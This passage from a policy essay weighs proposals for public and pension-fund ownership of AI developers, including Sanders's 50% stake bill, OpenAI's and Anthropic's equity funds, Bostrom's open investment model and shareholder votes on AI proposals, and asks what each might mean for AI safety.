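A seven-member body called the Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would suggest candidates for the chair and for three members who represent labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would suggest the vice-chair and specialists in fund management and privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

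A section-by-section summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the AI seat as one for an expert in AI safety. But the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, so an engineer who had never worked on safety could fill the seat.

Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job at one for five years after leaving the commission. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. But the Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, while the bill does not stagger the commissioners' terms. If all seven started together, a president could later replace them all at once.

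The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so if a developer wanted to release a profitable but poorly tested model, the commissioners would have to decide how much money the company should give up for safety.

They would also have to elect as many of the fund's representatives to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. The U.S. Senate text would loosen directors' usual duty of loyalty by letting these representatives pursue the commission's goals even when doing so hurt the company. Other shareholders could not challenge a board decision on the ground that it advanced those goals. These provisions may matter as much for AI safety as the size of the stake, because a board could delay a dangerous model without having to show that the delay was good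 for profits.

Another clause, which would bar the commission from using its votes in ways that would coordinate how rival companies compete, could limit what the fund did for safety. Developers sometimes say they cannot slow down alone because a competitor would overtake them. An owner of half of every American developer would be unusually well placed to solve this problem by asking them all to wait, but a court might treat a joint pause as illegal coordination. Shared safety tests would probably be easier to defend than a shared release date.

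The commission would have to publish all its votes at least every three months, so the public could check its record. It would also have to report each year on what "each commissioner" had done on company boards. This appears to be a drafting mistake, because the bill bars commissioners from serving on those boards. As written, the annual report might leave out the representatives who do serve on them.

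### Why supporters want a law

President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have said they like the idea of public ownership, though Altman considers a 50% stake too large and OpenAI has reportedly discussed 5%. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. The administration has been negotiating stakes in other industries one company at a time. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies, although only 15 of the deals had fully closed.

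Bearer-Friend and Polcz think that voluntary deals with AI companies would probably produce shares without votes, or contracts that only entitled the government to some revenue. Officials would negotiate in private, and the public might never learn what the companies received in return, which could include a promise of lighter regulation. This administration or the next could cancel a contract without asking anyone. A law would apply the same terms to every company, and those terms would be public in advance.

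They add that companies might prefer a law because it would protect them from unpredictable demands by the president. Their example is the government directives that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly. This argument seems unlikely to persuade many shareholders, who would give up half of their companies in exchange for predictability.

The argument about durability is more convincing, because Congress would normally need the president's signature to repeal the law, while an administration might be able to cancel a deal by itself. But the president would still have influence under the law by nominating every commissioner.

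### The democratic case

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, make a case for public ownership that depends very little on money. They warn that the shares could lose most of their value if AI turned out to be a bubble. Even at current valuations, they expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year, far below the $350 billion that Sanders's bill would let Congress spend.

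Wilkins and Tucker are mainly concerned that a few companies are making decisions that affect everyone. Voters do not choose OpenAI's board or decide whether Google's models should put user engagement ahead of accuracy. Customers have some influence because they can stop buying a product, but someone who loses a job to AI may never have been a customer. They argue that a public fund could bring citizens' preferences into these decisions, much as markets reflect the preferences of consumers.

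The connection between citizens and managers would be indirect. Citizens would elect a president and senators, who would appoint commissioners, who would elect directors, who would supervise the managers. A voter might care about AI safety but choose a president because of taxes or immigration. Regulation has a similar weakness, though, and a fund would at least give elected officials a way to influence decisions that no regulation covered.

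Wilkins and Tucker also value speed. Under President Biden, officials took two years to commit the money in a large climate fund, and Trump shut the programme down before it could do much. By contrast, within months of gaining partial control over U.S. Steel, the Trump administration made the company reopen a plant in Illinois. But the government's power came from a "golden share", a share with special rights that it obtained as a condition of a merger. The example supports the specially written interest in *Sharing the Algorithm* better than it supports a large block of ordinary shares, whose holder might have to wait until the next annual meeting to act.

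They concede that the government could use its shares badly. A cautious administration might always side with management, while a corrupt one might use company boards to enrich the president's family. Public ownership could also give companies more reason to spend money on elections. They propose that Congress oversee the government's votes as it oversees regulation, alongside reforms to campaign finance and the courts. Close oversight would make abuse harder but would also reduce the speed they see as an advantage.

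Critics on the left would rather wait for a government they trust. Wilkins and Tucker reply that AI is developing too quickly to wait, and that a later government can improve a flawed institution. Their precedent is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which President Hoover's administration set up in 1932 to provide emergency economic relief. Franklin Roosevelt's administration expanded it to pay for housing, energy and preparations for war.

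### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred the bill (S. 4825) to its Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no further action. The bill could face constitutional challenges, according to a congressional report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Sanders has since called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, as The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports.

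The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress should be friendlier to it. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But these majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, and Trump has resisted measures he thinks could hold the industry back (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

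## The case for a public stake without votes

A company can share its profits with the public while leaving its founders in charge if the public's shares carry no votes. Such a stake would do less than Sanders's bill to change how developers behave, but it might be much easier to get, because some developers have offered versions of it. Its supporters would use a fund to spread the income from AI and leave safety to regulators.

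### Altman's American Equity Fund

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an early version in March 2021. Altman (2021) expected AI to move income from workers to the owners of companies and land, making income taxes less and less effective at reducing inequality. His American Equity Fund would tax the owners instead. Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares.

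Altman estimated the payment at about $13,500 per adult after ten years. US companies were worth about $50 trillion at the time and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in value and that the tax would then reduce their value by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that sum would raise $3.4 trillion a year, to be divided among 250 million adults.

Under these figures, the fund would pay out everything it collects, so it would not build up a large stake of its own. The shares would go into citizens' accounts, and Altman did not say who would vote them. If citizens got the votes along with the shares, each would have very few.

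Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also thought shares would give the whole country a reason to support growth, because people who own shares want the price to rise. Citizens would get money from their shares, but the purpose was not to give them control. Altman added that the government would still have to balance the desire for higher share prices against the environment and human rights, so citizens would rely on the law for protection.

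### The Public Wealth Fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a 13-page policy paper. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the paper as a set of ideas to start a discussion, and by June the company had received more than 400 responses. According to Corsummit, one of the ideas is a nationally managed Public Wealth Fund that would get part of its starting money from AI companies. The fund would invest in AI developers and other businesses, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper deals with dangerous AI separately, through what The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes as containment playbooks for rogue systems.

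Investing so widely would help the fund if competition drives down the price of AI. Most of the gains may then go to the hospitals, banks and shops that use AI, and a fund that owned only developers would miss them. But a fund spread over thousands of companies would own very little of each developer, which is a drawback for anyone who wants influence.

A more concentrated proposal followed in the summer, when Altman reportedly suggested giving 5% of OpenAI's equity to a US sovereign wealth fund, as part of a pitch that included other major AI companies (AInauten News' *OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its equity* (2026)). The tax he proposed in 2021 would have collected that much in about two years and then kept collecting.

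The income would be modest. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the fund would hold about $700 billion at the June 2026 valuations his office used. A 5% annual payout would be $35 billion, or roughly $100 per American.

By October, Altman had spoken to lawmakers in both parties about sharing equity with the public. But the companies had not settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries, Boston 25 News reported. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The accounts invest in funds that track the US stock market, so such a donation would spread some of the wealth from AI without giving the federal government a stake in any developer.

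### Alaska's oil fund

The usual model for a fund that pays citizens is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields and charges companies a royalty, a share of the oil they produce or of its value. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of mineral royalties and lease income to go into the fund. Lawmakers can spend the investment earnings but not the principal.

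A state-owned corporation invests the money around the world in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The governor appoints its six trustees, four of whom are members of the public and two of whom run state departments.

Almost every Alaska resident, including children, has been able to claim a yearly dividend since 1982. Applicants normally need to have lived there for the whole previous calendar year and to intend to stay. The dividend was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. It once followed a formula based on the fund's earnings, but the legislature now decides each year how to divide a withdrawal of about 5% of the fund's value between dividends and public services.

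Alaskans share in oil wealth without electing the boards of oil companies. The state controls drilling through leases, permits and taxes, much as Altman would rely on the law to control AI companies.

The comparison is weaker on where the money comes from. Alaska owned the oil, so companies had to pay for it whether or not they made a profit. AI developers do not lease their models from anyone. Blasi argues from shared infrastructure, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz from training data, that the public is owed something similar. Even if they are right, shares in a developer produce no cash until the company pays a dividend or the fund sells some of them. Alaska also invests its oil money in a range of assets, whereas a fund that had to keep its AI shares would lose much of its value if the industry crashed.

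### Why supporters would leave out the votes

The best argument for giving up the votes is that a government might misuse them. Wilkins and Tucker admired how quickly the Trump administration made U.S. Steel reopen a plant. But a president with the same power over a developer could press it to change what its chatbot tells millions of voters about an election. Sanders's commission is supposed to be independent, but the president would nominate its members. A fund without votes would give politicians no board seats to fill with their allies.

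The managers of a fund without votes would also have an easier job, because they would not have to decide whether a model was safe to release or how much profit to give up to benefit workers. Regulators could make those decisions under rules that applied to every company, including developers in which the fund had no stake.

Existing owners also have less to fear from a stake without votes. A 5% gift of new shares would reduce the value of their holdings by about 5%, but the same people would still run the company. A board that agrees to the gift has no reason to challenge it in court as an unconstitutional taking of property, and a gift does not need a large majority in Congress.

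For someone mainly concerned with AI safety, these are reasons to think that a voteless fund would do little harm, but not to expect that it would make models safer.

### What the government got at Intel

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows that "without votes" can mean different things. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, a stake of about 9.9% for $8.9 billion. The money had already been set aside for Intel, which had expected to receive it as grants. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had stopped paying dividends the year before, so the stake brought in no regular income at first.

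The government received no board seat or special access to information. Its shares have votes, but it agreed to cast them as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions.

A government's promise to vote its shares with the board makes the board stronger. Suppose a company has 100 shares, the government owns ten of them, and the board wants a merger that needs a majority of the voting stock. If the government's shares have no votes, the board needs 46 of the other owners' 90 votes. If the government must vote with the board, the board needs only 41 of them. If the government has ordinary voting shares but doesn't vote them, the board needs 51. A fund that wanted to avoid shifting power between the board and the other owners would therefore need nonvoting shares.

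The deal also casts doubt on the claim that a passive stake keeps politicians from interfering in a company. Two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no part of Intel, President Trump publicly demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over past ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump and kept the job. A president can also put pressure on an AI developer through public attacks, export rules and federal contracts, whether or not the government has voting shares.

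### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic made its own pledge in October 2026, a month before it went public. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay specific groups of people directly, and Anthropic gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what it could address. None of the shares may go towards lobbying or political giving.

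Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than a public fund like Alaska's, so Anthropic controls both the shares and the spending. Citizens have no legal claim on the money and no say in who manages it. Experts told Boston 25 News that such a company also has fewer disclosure duties than a charitable foundation and, unlike a foundation, does not have to give away at least 5% of its assets each year. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

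Nobody will vote the shares while the fund holds them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they are Class N shares. Anthropic's listing document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives Class N shares the same rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy, except the right to vote. They generally become Class A shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated outsider. A charity that received some of them could therefore vote, although a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

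The fund's 5% is about 847 million shares, worth roughly $80 billion at $95 each (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*). Anthropic did not disclose the baseline at first, but UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* puts it at the listing price of $83 a share. With that baseline, the board could add the first 2% at $124.50. If it did, the fund would own about 7% of a company worth $2.1 trillion. Its stake would be worth nearly $150 billion, compared with $70 billion at the listing price.

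It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the transfer. After the November listing, UA.News reported that the fund had received its shares, while WFTV still said Anthropic planned to dedicate the 5%. In October, the company had promised to explain the fund's governance in the following months. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement was more a statement of intent to act later than an act in itself.

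### Influence without votes

Even without votes, a fund independent of the developer could put some pressure on it. Delaware gives stockholders a limited right to inspect company records whether or not their shares carry votes, so the fund could ask for the board's papers on safety tests. It could also criticise the company in public, and a complaint from a body representing every citizen would probably get attention. The fund could not put a proposal to the annual meeting, because federal rules reserve that right for people who can vote on the proposal.

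The fund might also go to court. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. In Delaware, stockholders can sue over this duty if they own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. A fund with 5% would qualify. But courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they balance these interests, and many ordinary investors in a listed developer could bring the same case.

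The threat of a sale could be more powerful. Anthropic's fund is due to receive almost as many shares as the company sold in its main public offering. If an independent fund held that many and announced that it was selling them over a safety dispute, the price could fall sharply. Raising money for data centres would cost the company more, and its employees' shares would be worth less. But the fund would lose money on every share it had not yet sold, and it would have no further influence over the company once it had sold them all. A fund with locked shares could not make the threat.

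The Intel agreement contains a more promising tool, a warrant that lets the government buy up to another 5% of Intel at a fixed price of $20 a share. The government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. If that happened while Intel's shares were trading well above $20, the government could buy shares at a discount, diluting the other owners.

A public fund could ask a developer for a similar warrant that took effect if the company released a model without completing agreed safety tests. The owners would then have a financial reason to keep the promise, and the fund would need no votes. The tests would be hard to define precisely enough for a court to tell whether the company had completed them. The warrant would also be much harder to get than a simple gift, because the company would be accepting a penalty for breaking its commitments.

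### Whether a gift buys lenient regulation

Some critics suspect the companies are offering shares to win goodwill. The newsletter Law4Startups sets Altman's 5% proposal beside lobbying against binding federal safety laws and transparency rules for data centres. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor" while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

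Giving the government shares could benefit a developer's owners even without an explicit deal. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives the government 5%, and Congress then considers a safety rule that would reduce the company's value by a tenth. If the gift makes Congress drop the rule, the owners have given up $50 billion in shares to avoid a $100 billion fall in the company's value. Passing the rule would cost the government $5 billion on its stake. If its shares carried no votes, the government would have a reason to protect the share price but no way to make the company safer as a shareholder.

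Supporters can reply that the government already has a larger interest in these companies' profits than a 5% stake would give it. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so when a profitable company earns $1 billion less, the Treasury usually loses about $210 million. A 5% owner's share of that drop in profit would be $50 million before tax. Congress still regulates banks and drug companies, even though they pay a lot of tax.

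This is a fair answer about the Treasury but a less convincing one about voters. Few people know how much corporate tax the government collects from a particular industry, whereas anyone can see when their yearly payment from an AI fund shrinks.

The terms of the gift could reduce the problem. A law could require every developer to hand over the same percentage at once and permanently, so companies would have nothing to withhold later. Anthropic's arrangement would be a poor model in this respect, because the board decides whether to add each further 2%. If a government fund depended on such decisions, a company could delay the next instalment while Congress debated a rule the company disliked.

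Spreading the fund's money across the whole economy, as OpenAI's paper suggests, would also help. A rule that hurt one developer would then barely affect the yearly payment, and if it prevented a serious accident, it could protect the value of the fund's other investments.

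## The case for using existing pension savings

The plans described so far need a new fund, and most also need a new law. But pension funds and state investment funds already own shares in AI companies on behalf of millions of workers and citizens. While politicians and AI executives were still discussing a national fund, some of the largest US public pension plans were about to profit from Anthropic's listing, as Hornstein noted in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

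If trustees used the votes attached to these shares, savers could influence AI companies without a levy or a tax, and without diluting existing owners. Unlike a fund holding only AI shares, pension funds may also have a financial reason to want AI companies to be cautious.

### Why a diversified fund might want caution

A universal owner is an investor whose holdings are spread so widely across the economy that harm done by one company costs it money on its other holdings. Large pension funds come close to being universal owners.

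Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including a frontier developer. Releasing a model before finishing its safety tests would add $50 billion to the developer's expected value. It would also carry a one-in-ten chance of an accident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down banks and hospitals. The accident would cost other companies $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $100 billion. The fund's share of the gain is $500 million and its share of the expected loss is $1 billion, so it does better if the developer waits. A founder who owns 10% of the developer and nothing else would gain $5 billion from the early release and bear none of the other companies' losses.

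Suppose a fund owns a fraction *a* of the developer and a fraction *b* of every other company. If the developer expects to gain *G* and the other companies expect to lose *L*, the fund should favour caution when *b* × *L* is greater than *a* × *G*. When the two fractions are equal, the fund should favour caution whenever the other companies' loss exceeds the developer's gain.

A fund with 5% of the developer and 1% of everything else would gain $2.5 billion from the early release and lose $1 billion, so it would have a financial reason to support the release. Sanders's fund would be an extreme case, because it would own half of each AI company and no banks or hospitals. Its commissioners would have a legal duty to consider public safety, but the fund's financial interests would often conflict with that duty.

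A universal owner has the clearest reason for caution when an accident could damage the whole economy. If other companies are worth $100 trillion, even a 1% chance of destroying them has an expected cost of $1 trillion, more than a developer could gain from almost any single release. But this calculation includes only harm that lowers the value of the fund's shares. A system that replaced call-centre workers could raise profits at the banks and airlines that had employed them, so the fund could gain from job losses among its own members.

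A fund with 1% of the market would also pay the full cost of a campaign for safer AI but receive only 1% of the benefit to shareholders. Funds can reduce this problem by campaigning together.

### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) while people, pension funds and governments around the world buy their shares. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them.

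In one version, anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could get shares with ten votes each. Founders and other key parties could receive shares with 1,000 votes each. A limit, perhaps 20%, would stop any single foreign country from buying too much of the company.

Bostrom hopes that rival countries would have less reason to race if they could share in the profits and decisions of the leading company. Powerful investors would also have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. He describes the model as close to the status quo and proposes it without great confidence.

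He compares his model with a nationalised US project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that world share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

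By this measure, shares would spread influence somewhat more evenly, but both figures are close to the maximum. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, although governments and charities could buy shares for them. The comparison also leaves out shares with extra votes, which would concentrate control further. His model has governments protect investors from expropriation, so it would probably rule out Sanders's tax, which takes half of a company's shares.

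Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objects that the model legitimises a huge windfall for founders and early investors. Dai thinks many of them have made a catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI. For this reason, Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion.

One reply is that these people invested under the existing rules, so governments should not confiscate their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on gains above $1 trillion. This would reduce the windfall but not address Dai's worry about rewarding people for taking risks with everyone else's future.

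The same worry applies to pension funds. A fund that buys new shares from a developer gives it money for chips and data centres. If the fund buys existing shares on the market, the money goes to the previous owner, although the extra demand may help the developer raise money later.

### Who holds what in 2026

Many savers own part of the AI industry through shares in large listed technology companies. About 10% of the money in British defined contribution pensions, where the payout depends on investment returns, is in seven US technology giants, according to PensionBee research described in Actuarial Post's *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI*. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil income, is worth about $2.3 trillion. Its Microsoft stake was worth about $50 billion, according to a filing described in MarketBeat's *Morningstar Investment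 Management LLC Decreases Stock Holdings in Microsoft Corporation $MSFT* (2026).

Pension money reached unlisted AI developers mainly through venture capital funds. Research by the Equable Institute, a nonprofit, found that at least 18 US public pension funds hold Anthropic through private investments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). The funds include CalPERS, which serves California's public employees, and the plan for Los Angeles firefighters and police.

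These stakes usually give the pension plan no vote. The plan joins the venture fund as a limited partner, so it supplies money but leaves the investment decisions to the venture firm, called the general partner. The venture firm also normally votes any shares the fund owns. General partners usually contribute less than 5% of the money, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*.

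Spark Capital, a venture firm with an Anthropic stake worth about $11 billion, raised money from public employees' pension plans in Los Angeles and Orange County. A Spark partner, Yasmin Razavi, is the only investor on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion Debut Rewrites Venture Capital's Playbook*. Pension savers therefore helped buy a stake that came with a board seat, but they did not choose Razavi and cannot replace her.

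Now that Anthropic is listed, venture funds may eventually pass its shares to their investors, including pension plans. A plan that received voting shares and kept them could vote them itself. Many plans will probably receive cash instead, or sell the shares to lock in their gains.

Some state funds bought shares directly. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three funding rounds. Its stake of about 1% was worth about $15 billion at the listing price, according to Chong in *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*. GIC plans to keep its shares, and it has helped Anthropic obtain computing infrastructure and expand abroad.

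Gulf News reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm founded with the emirate's state investor Mubadala, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An investor in all three loses less than an investor in only one when that developer delays a model and customers move to another. But MGX also invests in data centres, which gives it a reason to want the whole industry to grow quickly.

Ordinary pension funds can now buy shares too. Swedbank's pension funds in Estonia obtained about €6.26 million of Anthropic shares in the listing, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026). That holding is far too small to affect a vote by itself.

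### What shareholders have asked for

Votes on shareholder proposals are the main public record of investors' views on AI. Most proposals ask the board for a report and would not bind the company even if they passed. Only about 7% of shareholder proposals voted on at US companies in the 2026 season won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

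Shareholder proposals about AI have become more common, but average support for them at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

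The most detailed evidence comes from Alphabet's June 2026 meeting. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control more than half of the votes through a special class of shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that every share in that class supported the board and subtracting those votes from the total.

| Request to Alphabet | Main filer | Official support | Estimate without the founders' share class |
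|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | Trillium | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Report on risks from handling users' and cloud customers' data | Zevin Asset Management | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% |
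| Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| One vote for every share | NorthStar's pension plan and Mercy Investment | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Outside shareholders almost unanimously supported equal voting rights, but none of the AI proposals would have passed even if the founders' class of shares had not voted. None included a request for Alphabet to delay a model or test it for dangerous capabilities. To get such a request passed, a fund would have to persuade a large majority of other investors and overcome the founders' control.

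The audit committee proposal is the only one on the list that matches a change at Alphabet. The company set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. Alphabet created the committee eight months before the vote, so the proposal may have had little to do with that decision.

At Meta, a similar request about training data received 10.2% of the vote in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, so if he voted all of them against the proposal, at least a quarter of the other votes cast supported it. Another proposal, which requested a report on how Meta would meet its climate goals as AI used more energy, received 6.9%.

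The same climate request received 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, the highest result for any AI proposal at the three companies that year. Amazon has no founder with majority control, so this low support reflects what its investors wanted. Another Amazon proposal, for an AI advisory council focused on workers, received 0.001%. In 2025 Amazon shareholders had rejected a call for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, GeekWire reported. AI proposals at Apple also failed that year, and no named AI proposal there or at several other technology companies got beyond the low teens, according to UAO Research (2026).

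Microsoft's investors have shown more interest. In December 2025, over 26% of votes supported a request for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers, including armies, from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, and 55 other shareholders filed the request again for the meeting on December 8, 2026, and the board again opposes it. Together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

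Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit after news reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance. The Business and Human Rights Centre describes this as a response to the reports, not to a shareholder vote. Investors who ask for information may still help, because journalists and employees have more to examine when a company has to publish its checks.

### How Norway's fund votes

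Norway's fund publishes its voting decisions before meetings, so other investors can take them into account. In 2026 it backed Zevin's proposal at Alphabet, which cited Google's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The more than 40 investors who had joined the campaign together managed $1.15 trillion but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company, according to *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

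A director at Zevin called Norway's support a significant boost. Yet the proposal won only 6% of the votes, or an estimated 18.5% excluding the founders' class of shares. Some investors had campaigned against it, arguing that it singled out Israel.

The fund votes selectively. Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, also supported the report on AI misinformation and the proposal for equal votes. It opposed the proposals on training data, water, climate and the audit committee because it saw no significant gaps in how Alphabet managed or reported those risks. In its published guidelines, it expects boards to account for the wider social consequences of their companies' products. But the fund does not support proposals that impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods.

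Norway's fund might therefore vote for a request to disclose safety tests, but probably not for one to stop training a particular model. It also voted to re-elect all ten Alphabet directors, including those responsible for the policies it wanted the company to explain.

Norway's wealth fund backed five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta, including one for an assessment of AI's effects on data privacy. It withheld support from one director, John Elkann, because it doubted he had enough time for the job, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*.

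Norway also supported a proposal for a human rights assessment at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. The fund held 1.22% of the company's shares at the end of 2025 but only 0.89% of the votes, ThePrint reported. Palantir's founders had enough control to defeat the proposal, but 56% of investors outside the company's leadership voted for it, according to one of the nuns behind it. So most outside investors will sometimes back a request about how customers use a powerful technology.

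### New limits on shareholder proposals

US regulators are making these votes harder to hold. For decades, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot usually asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. In 2025 Amazon made twelve such requests. The staff agreed to five, the filers withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. For the 2026 season the staff stopped reviewing most requests, and Amazon left out all seven proposals it wanted to exclude.

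Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, argues that the change caused little disruption. Investors filed only six lawsuits over excluded proposals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. But a small investor may accept an unfair exclusion because a lawsuit costs too much.

The SEC's staff ended their remaining reviews under Rule 14a-8 in August 2026 (Keel, May and colleagues, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, 2026). In September the agency proposed to abolish the rule, which makes companies include eligible shareholder proposals in their voting materials. Its proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. The agency says the existing rule intrudes on state law without permission from Congress,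 according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

Texas law already lets companies there require anyone who files a shareholder proposal to hold at least $1 million in shares, Mondaq's *Texas Leads the Way* reports. A state pension fund could easily meet that threshold, but many individuals and small religious orders could not. Small investors like these file many of the proposals, so large funds may have fewer to vote on.

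Companies can keep the old system voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to apply the existing ownership thresholds for another year, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). It made the agreement with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the training-data proposal at Alphabet.

Shareholders would still vote on directors under the SEC's plan. A pension fund could oppose the chair of a board that ignored safety problems and announce its reasons in advance. That would put more pressure on a board than a request for a report, but funds would have to be willing to vote against directors much more often than Norway did at Alphabet.

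### Whether trustees may put safety ahead of profit

Pension trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to manage members' money prudently and in the members' interests. In the United States, this mainly means their financial interests. Trustees who supported a costly delay at an AI developer could be sued by members whose savings fell, even if the delay made many other people safer.

Supporters reply that a fund's financial interests extend beyond one company. The Business and Human Rights Centre argues that pension funds must protect the economic and social stability their members depend on. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager that backed Zevin's proposal, told Nolan that failures to manage human rights risks could lead to legal costs and reputational damage that hurt shareholders.

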